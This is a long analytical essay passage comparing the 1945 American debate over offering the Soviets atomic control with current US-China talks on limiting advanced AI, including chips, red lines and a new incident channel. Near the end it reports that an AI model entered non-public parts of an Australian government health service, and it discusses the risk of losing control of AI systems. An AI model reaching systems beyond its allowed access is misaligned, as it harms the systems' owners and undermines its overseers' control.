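The physicist Leo Szilard, who visited Byrnes in South Carolina that month, remembered him making much the same argument about Soviet behaviour in Eastern Europe. Szilard had gone to change Byrnes's mind and failed, so he was hardly a neutral witness, but others heard similar things. Stimson wrote in his diary on 4 September that Byrnes was very much against trying to cooperate with the Soviets on the bomb, and was looking forward to having it "in his pocket, so to speak" at the coming foreign ministers' conference. Byrnes also told him that Stalin had broken faith at Potsdam and that the United States couldn't rely on Soviet promises.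 John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, noted in his diary that Byrnes thought the Russians responded only to power and that the bomb would help him even if he never expressly threatened anyone with it.

Byrnes had practical reasons to wait. He had to negotiate peace treaties for countries such as Romania and Bulgaria, where the Soviet army was in control and the United States had little influence, and American soldiers were going home. If Washington offered to stop making bombs before the conference opened, it would give up its most impressive asset and get nothing in return for Eastern Europe. It could still offer partnership after the treaties were signed.

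Byrnes also thought there was time. In his 1947 memoir, *Speaking Frankly*, he recalled concluding from the experts' evidence that any other government would need at least seven to ten years to build a bomb. If that was right, a delay of several months for the peace talks would use up only a small part of the lead, so his plan didn't depend on Groves's estimate of twenty years.

The two men could therefore have agreed on the forecast and still disagreed about what to do. Byrnes treated the peace treaties and the control of the bomb as separate negotiations, so that doing one first would only briefly delay the other. Stimson thought the first negotiation would ruin the second, because the Soviets would learn from it how the United States used an advantage.

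Byrnes's plan also had a weakness. He wanted the bomb to influence Soviet diplomats without an explicit threat, but the United States had just fought alongside the Soviet Union and was very unlikely to attack it over who served in the Romanian cabinet. If Soviet leaders understood this, they could ignore the bomb during negotiations and build their own afterwards.

### A cabinet debate about something else

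Truman at first seemed to side with Stimson. According to Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), he agreed that "we must take Russia into our confidence" and encouraged Stimson to put his case to the cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Byrnes had been in London for ten days, so his deputy, Dean Acheson, attended in his place and supported Stimson.

The minutes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) show more support for Stimson than opposition. Six people, including Acheson and Stimson's own deputy, Robert Patterson, said they agreed with him. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, and Robert Hannegan, the Postmaster General, leaned toward agreeing. Three opposed him. Another three wanted to postpone any decision, after Julius Krug, who ran war production, proposed a six-month cooling-off period. James Forrestal, the Secretary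 of the Navy, promised to send a memorandum.

But most of them argued about whether to give away the secret of the bomb, instead of discussing the offer in Stimson's memorandum. Stimson had opened by saying that "we do not have a secret to give away", because the secret would give itself away. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, asked why the United States should hand over everything for nothing. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, wanted to "continue to carry a big stick". Truman had to point out that he was considering only an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial secrets. In the minutes, nobody mentions halting production, impounding the bombs or a three-power veto. Patterson later noted in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson had never proposed revealing how to manufacture the weapon.

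Newspapers soon repeated the confusion. Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret* reproduces a report that Truman was believed to favour keeping the secret from Stalin, who had refused to share Soviet weapons secrets during the war. But Truman had said in the cabinet room that relations with Moscow were improving and that a lasting peace required mutual trust. Once the public thought the choice was between keeping the bomb and giving it to Stalin, a president would have found it much harder to propose Stimson's plan.

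Truman asked for written opinions. Patterson repeated Stimson's terms and gave more weight to the forecast of when the Soviets could build a bomb. Since the experts were sure the Soviets could do so without help within twenty years at most, he thought the United States should do everything it could to prevent an arms race, even though it would enter one with the advantage.

Acheson's paper improved on Stimson's by adding the inspections Stimson had left out and by reducing the risk through smaller steps. Acheson (1945), in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, called secrecy futile and dangerous, and warned of how the joint work with Britain and Canada must look to Moscow. He proposed a gradual exchange of scientific information, followed by a mutual promise to give up further work on the weapon, with enough inspection for each side to have confidence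 in the other. The first approach to Moscow would reveal nothing substantial that wasn't already public, and Truman would explain his reasons to Congress and the public.

Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, thought the United States had missed the best moment to approach friendly countries, which was immediately after using the bomb (Ickes 1945, *Pages 65-66* of the same files). He wanted scientists from the three main Allies to meet first and work out technical controls and mutual inspection, so that a larger political conference could build on their work. In a separate memorandum (*Pages 61-63*), the Interior Department went further than Stimson and proposed sharing scientific information freely and renouncing atomic weapons.

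The opponents gave several reasons. Vinson (1945), in *Pages 72-75*, argued mainly that the United States would get nothing back from a government as secretive as the Soviet one. He would consider pooling military information only when other countries were willing to reveal their own. He also cited the Washington naval conference of the 1920s, the same precedent Aschenbrenner uses against an AI treaty, and feared that Congress would never agree to compulsory military training if the United States gave up the secret.

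Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, doubted that the Soviets could build a bomb at all. Anderson (1945), in *Pages 10-14*, wrote that Americans had a unique genius for technological innovation and that everyone he had asked opposed sharing the secret. His confidence in a lasting lead conflicted with what the scientists had told Stimson. His point about public opinion was stronger, because an agreement that voters rejected would not have survived for long. Clark suggested, in *Pages 56-57*, that Truman ask Congress to consider the question.

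Forrestal made the bluntest case. In a passage reproduced by Pocketmags, he argued that the United States shouldn't try to buy Soviet understanding and sympathy: "We tried that once with Hitler. There are no returns on appeasement." He based part of this on a crude generalisation about how "Oriental" peoples think, which is worthless as evidence. But he also said that Washington needed a longer record of dealing with the Soviets before it trusted them, a reasonable answer to Stimson's lesson about trust. Forrestal (1945), in *Pages 67-68*, advised Truman to bide his time or, failing that, to take the matter to the UN Security Council, the kind of forum Stimson had warned against.

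The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, accepted Byrnes's view of what to withhold and much of Stimson's view about when to start talking. In *Pages 69-71*, they advised keeping the secrets for now, since other countries would need several years to catch up, and they thought Moscow might see a one-sided disclosure as weakness. But they also wanted prompt political efforts to prevent an arms race, because the United States would be very vulnerable to atomic attack once others had the bomb.

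### From London to Moscow

While the cabinet argued, Byrnes tried out his approach at the foreign ministers' conference in London, which ran from 11 September to 2 October. Early in the conference, according to the diary of Byrnes's aide Walter Brown, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes replied that Southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that if Molotov didn't stop stalling he would pull the bomb out and let him have it. Molotov laughed. Stimson had used the same image in his memorandum only days before.

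Molotov conceded very little. Byrnes refused to recognise the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria, and Molotov objected to letting France and China take part in drafting certain treaties. Byrnes also tried to reassure Molotov by offering a long-term treaty to keep Germany disarmed, but that didn't produce an agreement either. The ministers went home without issuing a joint statement. The first time Byrnes tried to use the bomb as leverage, it didn't give him the advantage he had expected. One failed conference can't prove that the bomb made Molotov more stubborn, since the two sides had many other disagreements.

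Truman, meanwhile, took steps toward both positions. On 3 October he told Congress that almost all scientists agreed that the essential theory was already widely known, and that foreign researchers could catch up in time. Time's *International Heads Up* concluded that there was no lasting secret to share or keep. Truman planned to talk first to Britain and Canada, then to other countries. On 8 October he told reporters that the United States wouldn't share its engineering knowledge and that other countries would have to catch up on their own.

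Byrnes was still resisting an approach to Moscow three weeks after London, but he now gave a different reason. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that on 23 October he described a visit from Oppenheimer, who had told him that Washington should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes had answered that he admired Oppenheimer as a scientist, but that Oppenheimer wasn't responsible for international affairs and didn't know the facts about them.

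Byrnes then made what was probably his best argument, that cooperation on the bomb would depend on free inspection at all times. American representatives could hardly move around or get information in Romania and Bulgaria, he said, and conditions in the Soviet Union were worse. He had asked Oppenheimer whether full inspection was possible there, and by his account Oppenheimer finally admitted that the situation was pretty bad. Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson, defended the September memorandum as providing for a "right of visitation". The memorandum contains no such right, so Byrnes had identified a real gap in Stimson's plan.

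Byrnes's argument also differed from the one he had made before the London conference. If the difficulty was inspection, having the bomb wouldn't solve it, and somebody would eventually have to ask the Soviets what inspection they would allow.

British pressure sped up American planning. Prime Minister Clement Attlee wanted to discuss the bomb in person, and Truman agreed to receive him in November together with his Canadian counterpart, Mackenzie King. Shortly before they arrived, Byrnes asked Bush for a plan. Bush suggested starting with an exchange of basic science, moving on to inspections, and only later limiting the material for bombs, so that each stage would test Soviet intentions before the United States gave up anything vital. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists Bush's plan among the main proposals of the period.

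On 15 November the three leaders issued a declaration along these lines. They accepted that no country could keep a monopoly, and offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would do the same. They would not share practical knowledge until there were enforceable safeguards against its use for weapons. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission that would work in stages and propose measures for inspection and for eliminating atomic weapons.

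This gave the Soviet Union a place in the negotiations, but not in the way Stimson had recommended. The three governments that had built the bomb together agreed on their position and announced it publicly, so Moscow learned the terms when everyone else did. The declaration also began by sending the subject to the United Nations, a step Stimson had wanted to leave until the end.

Byrnes had not mentioned the bomb in the formal talks in London and had hoped it would influence the other issues, but he then changed course. On 23 November, without first consulting the British, he proposed that the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers meet in Moscow in December. He put atomic energy on the agenda and took Conant as an adviser. In Moscow he asked Molotov to join the United States and Britain in sponsoring the UN commission.

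When Byrnes briefed leading senators before he left, his plans alarmed Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, and Tom Connally, the Democrat who chaired the foreign relations committee. They feared that he would exchange information before any inspections were in place. They complained to Truman, and Acheson relayed their concerns to Byrnes, who answered that he didn't intend to go beyond the November declaration. Stimson's offer was much bolder, and it would probably have met the same objections in September.

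Molotov moved the subject from the top of the agenda to the bottom, but he accepted the commission with few changes. The most important change made the commission report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Byrnes also obtained small changes to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, after which the United States would be prepared to recognise them. He made more progress in ten days in Moscow than in three weeks in London, partly because he asked for less.

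| | Stimson, 11 September | Three-power declaration, 15 November | Byrnes in Moscow, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approach to the Soviets | A direct American proposal, after talks with Britain | A public statement by the United States, Britain and Canada | A meeting of three foreign ministers, based on the November declaration |
| Who would work out the terms | The three main Allies, then other countries | A UN commission | A UN commission reporting to the Security Council |
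| American bomb production | Stops if Britain and the Soviet Union also agree to stop | Continues while the commission works | Continues while the commission works |
| Inspection | Not mentioned | Needed before any sharing of practical knowledge | The same, in stages |

By December Byrnes had adopted part of Stimson's method. He was talking directly to the Soviets about the bomb and no longer demanding a settlement in Eastern Europe first, but he had not adopted Stimson's offer. American factories would keep making bombs during the negotiations, and the Soviet Union would have to accept inspectors before it received anything of military value. The UN General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, and in June the United States presented it with a detailed proposal, the Baruch Plan.

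## What 1945 does and does not show

Byrnes expected the American monopoly to make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, while Stimson expected it to make them more distrustful and more determined to build a bomb. Neither man could see what Stalin was telling his own officials. Historians have been able to read much of it since Soviet archives began to open around 1990, so they can check both forecasts.

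### What the bomb gained for Byrnes

Stalin directed Molotov by cable throughout the London conference. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov 1999) published many of the messages. On 12 September, a day after the conference opened, Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania. The next day he added that they shouldn't be afraid if the meeting ended without major decisions. By 27 September he was demanding "complete adamancy" and predicting that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes.

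Molotov was slightly more flexible. In *Molotov telegram to Stalin* (1945), sent on 28 September, he agreed that failure was better than significant concessions, but he wanted to make a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan. The Americans gave way on neither, and the conference collapsed.

Byrnes's forecast was therefore wrong about London. It is harder to tell whether the bomb made Stalin more stubborn. Pechatnov thinks Stalin was extra tough because he wanted to devalue the new American weapon. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, agrees that Stalin feared looking weak and inviting more pressure. But the cables Pechatnov quotes from the conference are about Romania, Italy, Japan and procedure, and none mentions the bomb. Stalin considered control of Eastern Europe vital and might have refused to compromise even without the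 bomb.

The bomb was also less useful for bargaining than Byrnes had assumed. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about David Holloway's book of the same name, quotes his conclusion that Washington never devised a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. The United States had only nine atomic weapons in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Soviet leaders knew the number was small because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, was spying for them. As late as May 1949, according to Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

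The United States had a monopoly on the bomb, then, but not a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner could fairly say that Byrnes's failure doesn't show what would happen if the United States could disarm its rival. The failure is more of a problem for Anthropic, which hopes that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make China more cooperative. Byrnes had a larger advantage than that over the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, and he still didn't get what he wanted in Romania.

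Byrnes did better in Moscow in December, but Stalin thought the Americans were the ones giving way. On 9 December, before the meeting, Stalin told his closest colleagues that Soviet tenacity had already forced Byrnes to leave China and France out of the meeting. He concluded that the Soviet Union would achieve nothing serious with the United States and Britain if it gave in to intimidation. If Stalin learned anything about bargaining from the bomb that autumn, it seems to have been that refusing to make concessions worked.

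The monopoly probably did have some value as a deterrent. Holloway thinks it made Soviet leaders more cautious about war as well as less willing to compromise, and gave Americans the confidence to promise in 1949 to defend Western Europe. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, although those planes couldn't carry atomic bombs. Discouraging Stalin from starting a war was easier than persuading him to loosen his grip on Romania, which his army already controlled.

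### What started the Soviet race

The Soviet Union did race for the bomb, as Stimson had predicted, but the timing doesn't fit his explanation very well.

*David Holloway's Interview* (2018) estimates that the Soviet atomic project had about 1,000 people, or perhaps fewer, in early 1945. In May, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Soviet spies had been sending good information since 1941, but Beria suspected that it was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Soviet leaders felt no great urgency even when they knew that an American test was close.

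Soviet leaders changed their minds after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the State Defense Committee created a Special Committee under Beria. Its job covered everything from finding uranium to producing a bomb, and Beria was also to organise more spying abroad. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

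Stalin signed that order 22 days before Stimson finished his memorandum and Byrnes met Molotov in London. Byrnes's diplomacy therefore can't have started the race, and Truman could not have prevented it by taking Stimson's advice in September. Stimson himself mentioned evidence that the work might already have begun.

Byrnes's approach might still have sped up the Soviet programme. In January 1946, after the London and Moscow meetings, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense. But the project already had top priority, and more anger at Byrnes would not have done much to relieve its most serious shortage, which was uranium. In August 1945 Soviet officials didn't know where they would find enough of it, and they discovered the large deposits in East Germany only in 1946.

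The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after Stalin's order. It was 20 months later than his government had planned but several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. Bush and Conant's forecast of three or four years was the closest; Byrnes had predicted seven to ten years and Groves 20. Carnegie Quarterly gives estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without information from spies. Perfect American security would therefore have prolonged the monopoly by two or three years, which supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on locking down the laboratories, but the monopoly would still have ended.

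Stimson also predicted that relations would sour and that an agreement would become harder to reach. Both happened, and Holloway believes the bomb contributed to the collapse of the wartime alliance. He puts some of the blame on Stalin's tactic of showing that he wouldn't be intimidated, which apparently ended cooperation sooner than Stalin had expected. The two governments were already quarrelling about Eastern Europe before Hiroshima. Stimson's forecast would probably have come true to some extent even if Truman had followed his advice.

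### Whether Stalin would have accepted

Truman never made Stimson's offer, so Stalin never had to accept or reject it. The ministers in London didn't discuss international control of atomic energy either. Hansard's *HC Deb 10 October 1945 vol 414 c240W* records that Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin answered "No, Sir" when a member of the British Parliament asked whether they had. Historians have had to judge the offer's chances from how the two governments behaved at other times.

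In a 1996 article reproduced by Omnilogy, James Chace thinks a direct approach to the Soviet Union might well have led to an agreement to check the spread of nuclear weapons. He tells the story mainly from the American side, and his best evidence from the Soviet side is that Molotov accepted the proposed UN atomic commission in December with very little argument, which surprised Conant. Chace regards this as a rare moment of accommodation that the Cold War soon ended.

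Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko interpret the same event differently in their 2008 book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, which draws on Soviet as well as American records. According to Bischof's summary in *The Nuclear Age* (2010), Stalin took the advice of a relatively moderate diplomat, Maxim Litvinov, and put on a show of cooperation. He knew he could stop anything he disliked with the Soviet veto in the Security Council, and meanwhile he made the bomb his "problem No. 1". This explanation seems more convincing than Chace's because it accounts for the main change Molotov insisted on in Moscow, which was that the commission should report to the Security Council.

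Two other historians, Gar Alperovitz and Barton Bernstein, rely heavily on the diaries of American officials. Stimson's diary mentions a "master card". Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote in his diary in May 1945 that Truman wanted to delay meeting Stalin until after the first atomic test. Burr explains that both historians use such evidence to argue, with different emphases, that American leaders expected the bomb to give them leverage over Moscow. Alperovitz uses the Davies entry to support his argument about atomic diplomacy, but other historians deny that the bomb influenced the date of the meeting.

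If Alperovitz is right, American pressure deserves more of the blame for the Cold War, and it is easier to believe that Truman missed a chance. But the diaries are evidence of what Americans hoped to get from Stalin, not of what he would have signed. Bernstein was more cautious about a lost opportunity, concluding in a 1974 article on international control that neither government was prepared to take the risks that the other required.

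Holloway argues that Stalin probably would not have agreed to international control even if the Americans had kept him informed before they used the bomb. In his view, Stalin saw the American monopoly as a greater danger than the bomb itself, and a Soviet bomb as the obvious solution.

Stimson's offer differed slightly because it included a halt to American production as well as information. Holloway's reasoning still applies, because the halt would have frozen the monopoly that worried Stalin. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the UN negotiations, came to a similar conclusion 40 years later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes him as saying he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his either.

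There is also some evidence of how Stalin received a friendly American proposal that week, a treaty Byrnes offered in London to keep Germany disarmed. Molotov wanted to support it if the Americans gave some ground on the Balkans. Stalin replied on 22 September, the day after Truman's cabinet debated Stimson's plan, that he believed the treaty had four hidden aims: to distract attention from Japan, to let the United States and Britain take charge of Europe's future, to weaken the Soviet Union's existing alliances there, and to weaken any future ones. Since he suspected these motives behind a promise to disarm Germany, he would probably also have suspected a trick in an American offer to stop making bombs.

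The 1946 negotiations came closer to testing whether Stalin wanted a deal, although the American terms were very different from Stimson's. The Baruch Plan would have required thorough inspections and penalties for violators, and removed the Soviet veto over atomic matters. Molotov called it a device for preserving the American monopoly and wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first. In November Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system. At the end of the year ten members of the UN commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

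Craig and Radchenko doubt that either side was serious, and argue that the Baruch Plan was never meant to be acceptable to Moscow. Carew (2009) explains their view of the American side in a review of their book. Early in 1946, while Acheson and his colleagues were drafting a more generous plan, the press revealed that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had penetrated the atomic project. Truman concluded that being seen to accommodate Moscow would be political suicide. Carew complains that the book relies too much on speculation, though any account of what would have happened involves some speculation.

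The spy scandal counts in favor of Stimson's timing, because the American public hadn't yet heard about it in September 1945. But Senator Connally was already calling for complete secrecy, and Truman would have needed to win over senators like him while trying to win over Stalin.

Stimson's offer would therefore very probably not have stopped the Soviet bomb, though it might have made relations somewhat less hostile. It would also have done less harm than his opponents feared. Stalin already had a crash programme and spies inside the American one, so the offer could hardly have helped Soviet engineers much.

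The bigger risk was that Stalin would agree and then cheat. Without the inspections Acheson wanted to add, the United States might have stopped at a handful of bombs while Soviet engineers kept working in secret until 1949.

### Where the comparison with AI fits

People on both sides of the AI debate can agree with parts of Stimson's proposal. He wanted to make his offer while only the United States had the weapon, which is roughly when Aschenbrenner would make his. But he resembles the supporters of early engagement in that he wanted to approach Moscow as a future partner, without threats, and to limit American work as well as Soviet work.

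| | American position at the time | What Washington would do first | Closest AI position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Building a bomb, with no test yet | Tell Moscow about the project and discuss control | Talks before anyone has a decisive lead |
| Stimson, September 1945 | The only country with the bomb | Offer a mutual halt | Aschenbrenner in timing, early engagement in manner |
| Byrnes, September 1945 | The only country with the bomb | Negotiate peace treaties with the bomb in the background | Anthropic's hope that a large lead will bring cooperation |

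Niels Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 is the closest match for early engagement, because he wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb existed. *The thinkability of nuclear weapons* reports that he thought an approach would be harder after a successful test and harder still after the United States had used the bomb, because by then any offer would sound like a threat. The Arms Control Association credits him with persuading Bush and Conant that international control would be safer than secrecy. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush warned that if Roosevelt and Churchill kept the bomb to themselves, the Soviet Union might make extraordinary secret efforts to catch up, leading to a clash perhaps 20 years later. Bohr's timing had an advantage over Stimson's, since the Soviet project was still tiny and Stalin would have had less to give up. But Holloway's "probably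 not" applies most directly to Bohr's proposal. An American envoy might even have convinced Stalin that his spies were right and prompted him to start the crash programme a year early. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea, so Bohr's approach is as untested as Stimson's.

The comparison is weakest on the size of the lead. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1945, whereas most estimates put Chinese models only months behind American ones. The smaller lead gives Washington less to bargain with than Truman had. It also makes a freeze less one-sided, because China would keep useful, fairly advanced AI, while Stimson's terms would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb. China could therefore accept a freeze more easily than Stalin could have, though it would still have to accept being behind.

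Byrnes and Stimson were also arguing about a weapon that had destroyed two cities. Superintelligence is still a forecast, and Chinese officials may doubt it as Beria doubted his spies' reports. Four years of those reports led the Soviets to start only a small project, but Hiroshima led them to start a huge one within two weeks. If Chinese leaders react similarly, American warnings about superintelligence may not worry them much, but a convincing demonstration could make them devote the whole country's industry to catching up.

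That is a serious difficulty for a plan to make the offer only after the United States has clearly won. Aschenbrenner would reply that China would no longer have time to catch up. The Soviet Union needed four years, and he expects superintelligence to give the leader overwhelming military power much faster than that. If he is wrong about the speed, the demonstration meant to persuade China to negotiate might instead prompt it to start a crash programme.

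The American attempt to control uranium is a useful comparison for export controls on chips. Groves tried to keep the world's supply in Western hands, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the known uranium and thorium. Once uranium became a Soviet priority, geologists found plenty of it in territory the Soviet army occupied. Advanced chips are harder to replace than ore, because China has to learn to make both the chips and the machines that produce them. But Groves's experience is a reason to distrust any estimate of how long a shortage will last that assumes the other side won't try much harder to end it.

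Another difference is who owns the technology. In 1945 the American government owned the bomb factories, and Truman could have ordered them to stop. Competing private companies build American AI, so a president would need new laws or the companies' agreement before promising China a halt. The bomb was also more secret. Stalin needed spies to learn about it, but Chinese developers can study many American models by using them, and can train their own models on the answers.

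Finally, an atomic bomb could not escape the control of the people who built it. Stalin could remove the danger he saw in the American monopoly by building a Soviet bomb, but China could not protect itself from an uncontrollable American AI system by building its own. Rushing to build a second superintelligence would create another chance of losing control. This gives Beijing a reason, which Stalin didn't have, to accept mutual limits. That reason matters only if Chinese leaders think the danger is real. If they don't, they may well conclude, as Stalin did, that they should respond to an American monopoly by building their own.

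## China's position and the results of official talks

Whether China would accept a deal, now or later, depends on what a few people in Beijing want. If Chinese leaders are trying to build superintelligence first, they will resist any limit on AI capabilities and be tempted to break one. If they mainly want AI to make the economy grow, they would lose much less by giving up superintelligence.

### Growth or superintelligence

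The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about growth. In August 2025 its "AI Plus" plan told officials to spread AI through industry, science, healthcare and public services. Its adoption targets were more than 70% use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it set no date for superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest with the United States would probably have chosen different targets.

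China's behaviour over chips also suggests that its leaders expect a long competition, in which relying on American suppliers is more dangerous than losing time. If they thought that a few months could decide everything, they would want every advanced chip they could get. But AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen meeting Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, which he attributed to Chinese efforts to build their own chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Bessent's remark is imperfect evidence, since he was defending American policy and the orders may have been low for other reasons, such as the licence conditions.

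The evidence that China is racing comes mainly from its companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called human-level AI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said his company is aiming for human-level AI, and Xi included him in a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. The government's 2017 development plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, although that doesn't require superintelligence.

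The government may therefore want growth while supporting companies that want much more. Rendall and colleagues' doubt that Beijing is racing still looks better supported than the opposite view, although published plans would not reveal a secret programme. It is much harder to know how long their view will remain correct, because governments can change their minds quickly, as Soviet leaders did about the bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima.

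China's economic aims are a better reason to expect agreement on a high ceiling on AI capabilities than on a low one. Under the low ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, Chinese companies could keep putting existing models into factories and hospitals, but they could not train much better ones. Plan A would set the ceiling near the level of top human experts, which would leave far more room for economic growth.

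### Human control, pace and chips

Xi has repeatedly called for humans to stay in control of AI, including at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he also asked for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). American diplomats can quote these statements back to their Chinese counterparts, but the statements don't specify which AI systems China would agree not to build. A leader can also safely call for strict global rules when he expects the United States to refuse them.

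Some Chinese experts have been more specific. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed several "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Depending on how governments defined approval, this rule could forbid the fully automated AI research that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. The scientists included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's most respected computer scientists. Yao doesn't speak for the government, but his support makes it harder to argue that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI.

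Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has also held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. Participants have discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how humans should supervise those weapons. In 2024, after several years of these talks, the Chinese and American governments made a narrow promise about human control of nuclear weapons. This may show that unofficial talks can prepare ideas for leaders to use later, though it isn't publicly known how much this dialogue contributed.

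Chinese officials have been much less receptive to the idea of slowing down. The commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as a Cold War script in September 2026, but the essay's terms would have kept China behind. The ministry might respond differently to a slowdown that let China catch up, as Goldstein and Salib propose. However, Chinese officials don't seem to have suggested such terms themselves, which they could easily have done in response to the essay if they were eager for a mutual slowdown.

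The foreign ministry has also criticised the idea of a coalition that excludes China. On 16 November a reporter asked about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to China News Service, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries shouldn't form closed, exclusive circles or divide the field by ideology.

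Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at the Shanghai conference. These partnerships are a problem for Amodei's 2024 plan for a growing coalition of democracies. The partners may not help China much technically, since few poorer countries make advanced chips, but they make it less likely that China will ever feel isolated enough to accept the coalition's terms.

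Asia Times also reported Chinese commentators' claim that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Stalin had read Byrnes's concessions in much the same way. State media commentary is a poor guide to what Xi believes. Still, an American president who offers talks should expect some people in Beijing to see the offer as weakness, especially if it comes just after an impressive Chinese release.

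### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Seth Center and Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and now at Anthropic, led the American side. The governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement and set no date for another session. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules.

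Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the commitment, and China's account contained similar language. This is still the clearest agreement the two governments have reached on AI. The commitment was new for China but not for the United States, which had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022.

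The presidents did not say in the statement whether an AI system could interpret radar warnings or recommend a launch. If a commander had only a few minutes to accept or reject an AI system's advice, a human would formally be in control, but the AI might in practice have made the decision. The presidents also provided no way to check compliance. That matters less than it would for a limit on AI development, since neither government has much to gain by letting software start a nuclear war.

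Official AI talks, which had produced very little, then stopped for most of two years, during which Trump returned to office. When he visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them. Fudan University (2026) described the result as a more pragmatic framework for dealing with AI and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, gives a less hopeful assessment, and its introduction refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

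### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first session took place in New York just before Xi's state visit in September. Chinese state television reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), the session was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations.

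The same negotiators therefore handled both AI and tariffs. Bessent and He can offer concessions that technical experts could not, including on chips if their presidents allow it. But a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks, which is why Thorbecke wants to keep the two separate. It is also unclear how much either man's staff knows about controlling advanced AI.

On 26 September both governments published what Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives AI three sentences. The two countries would establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House used its own name for the technology and promised the next exchange "by" November, but its wording was otherwise nearly the same.

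The channel could be the more useful of the two. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese computer network, Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, but only if each side knows when to send one and how to respond. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

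It is hard to decide which incidents should trigger an alert. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that amounted to national security threats, according to Stan. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident was probably too minor to count as a threat to China's national security, but Chinese officials might have learned more from it about the risk of losing control than from a polished briefing.

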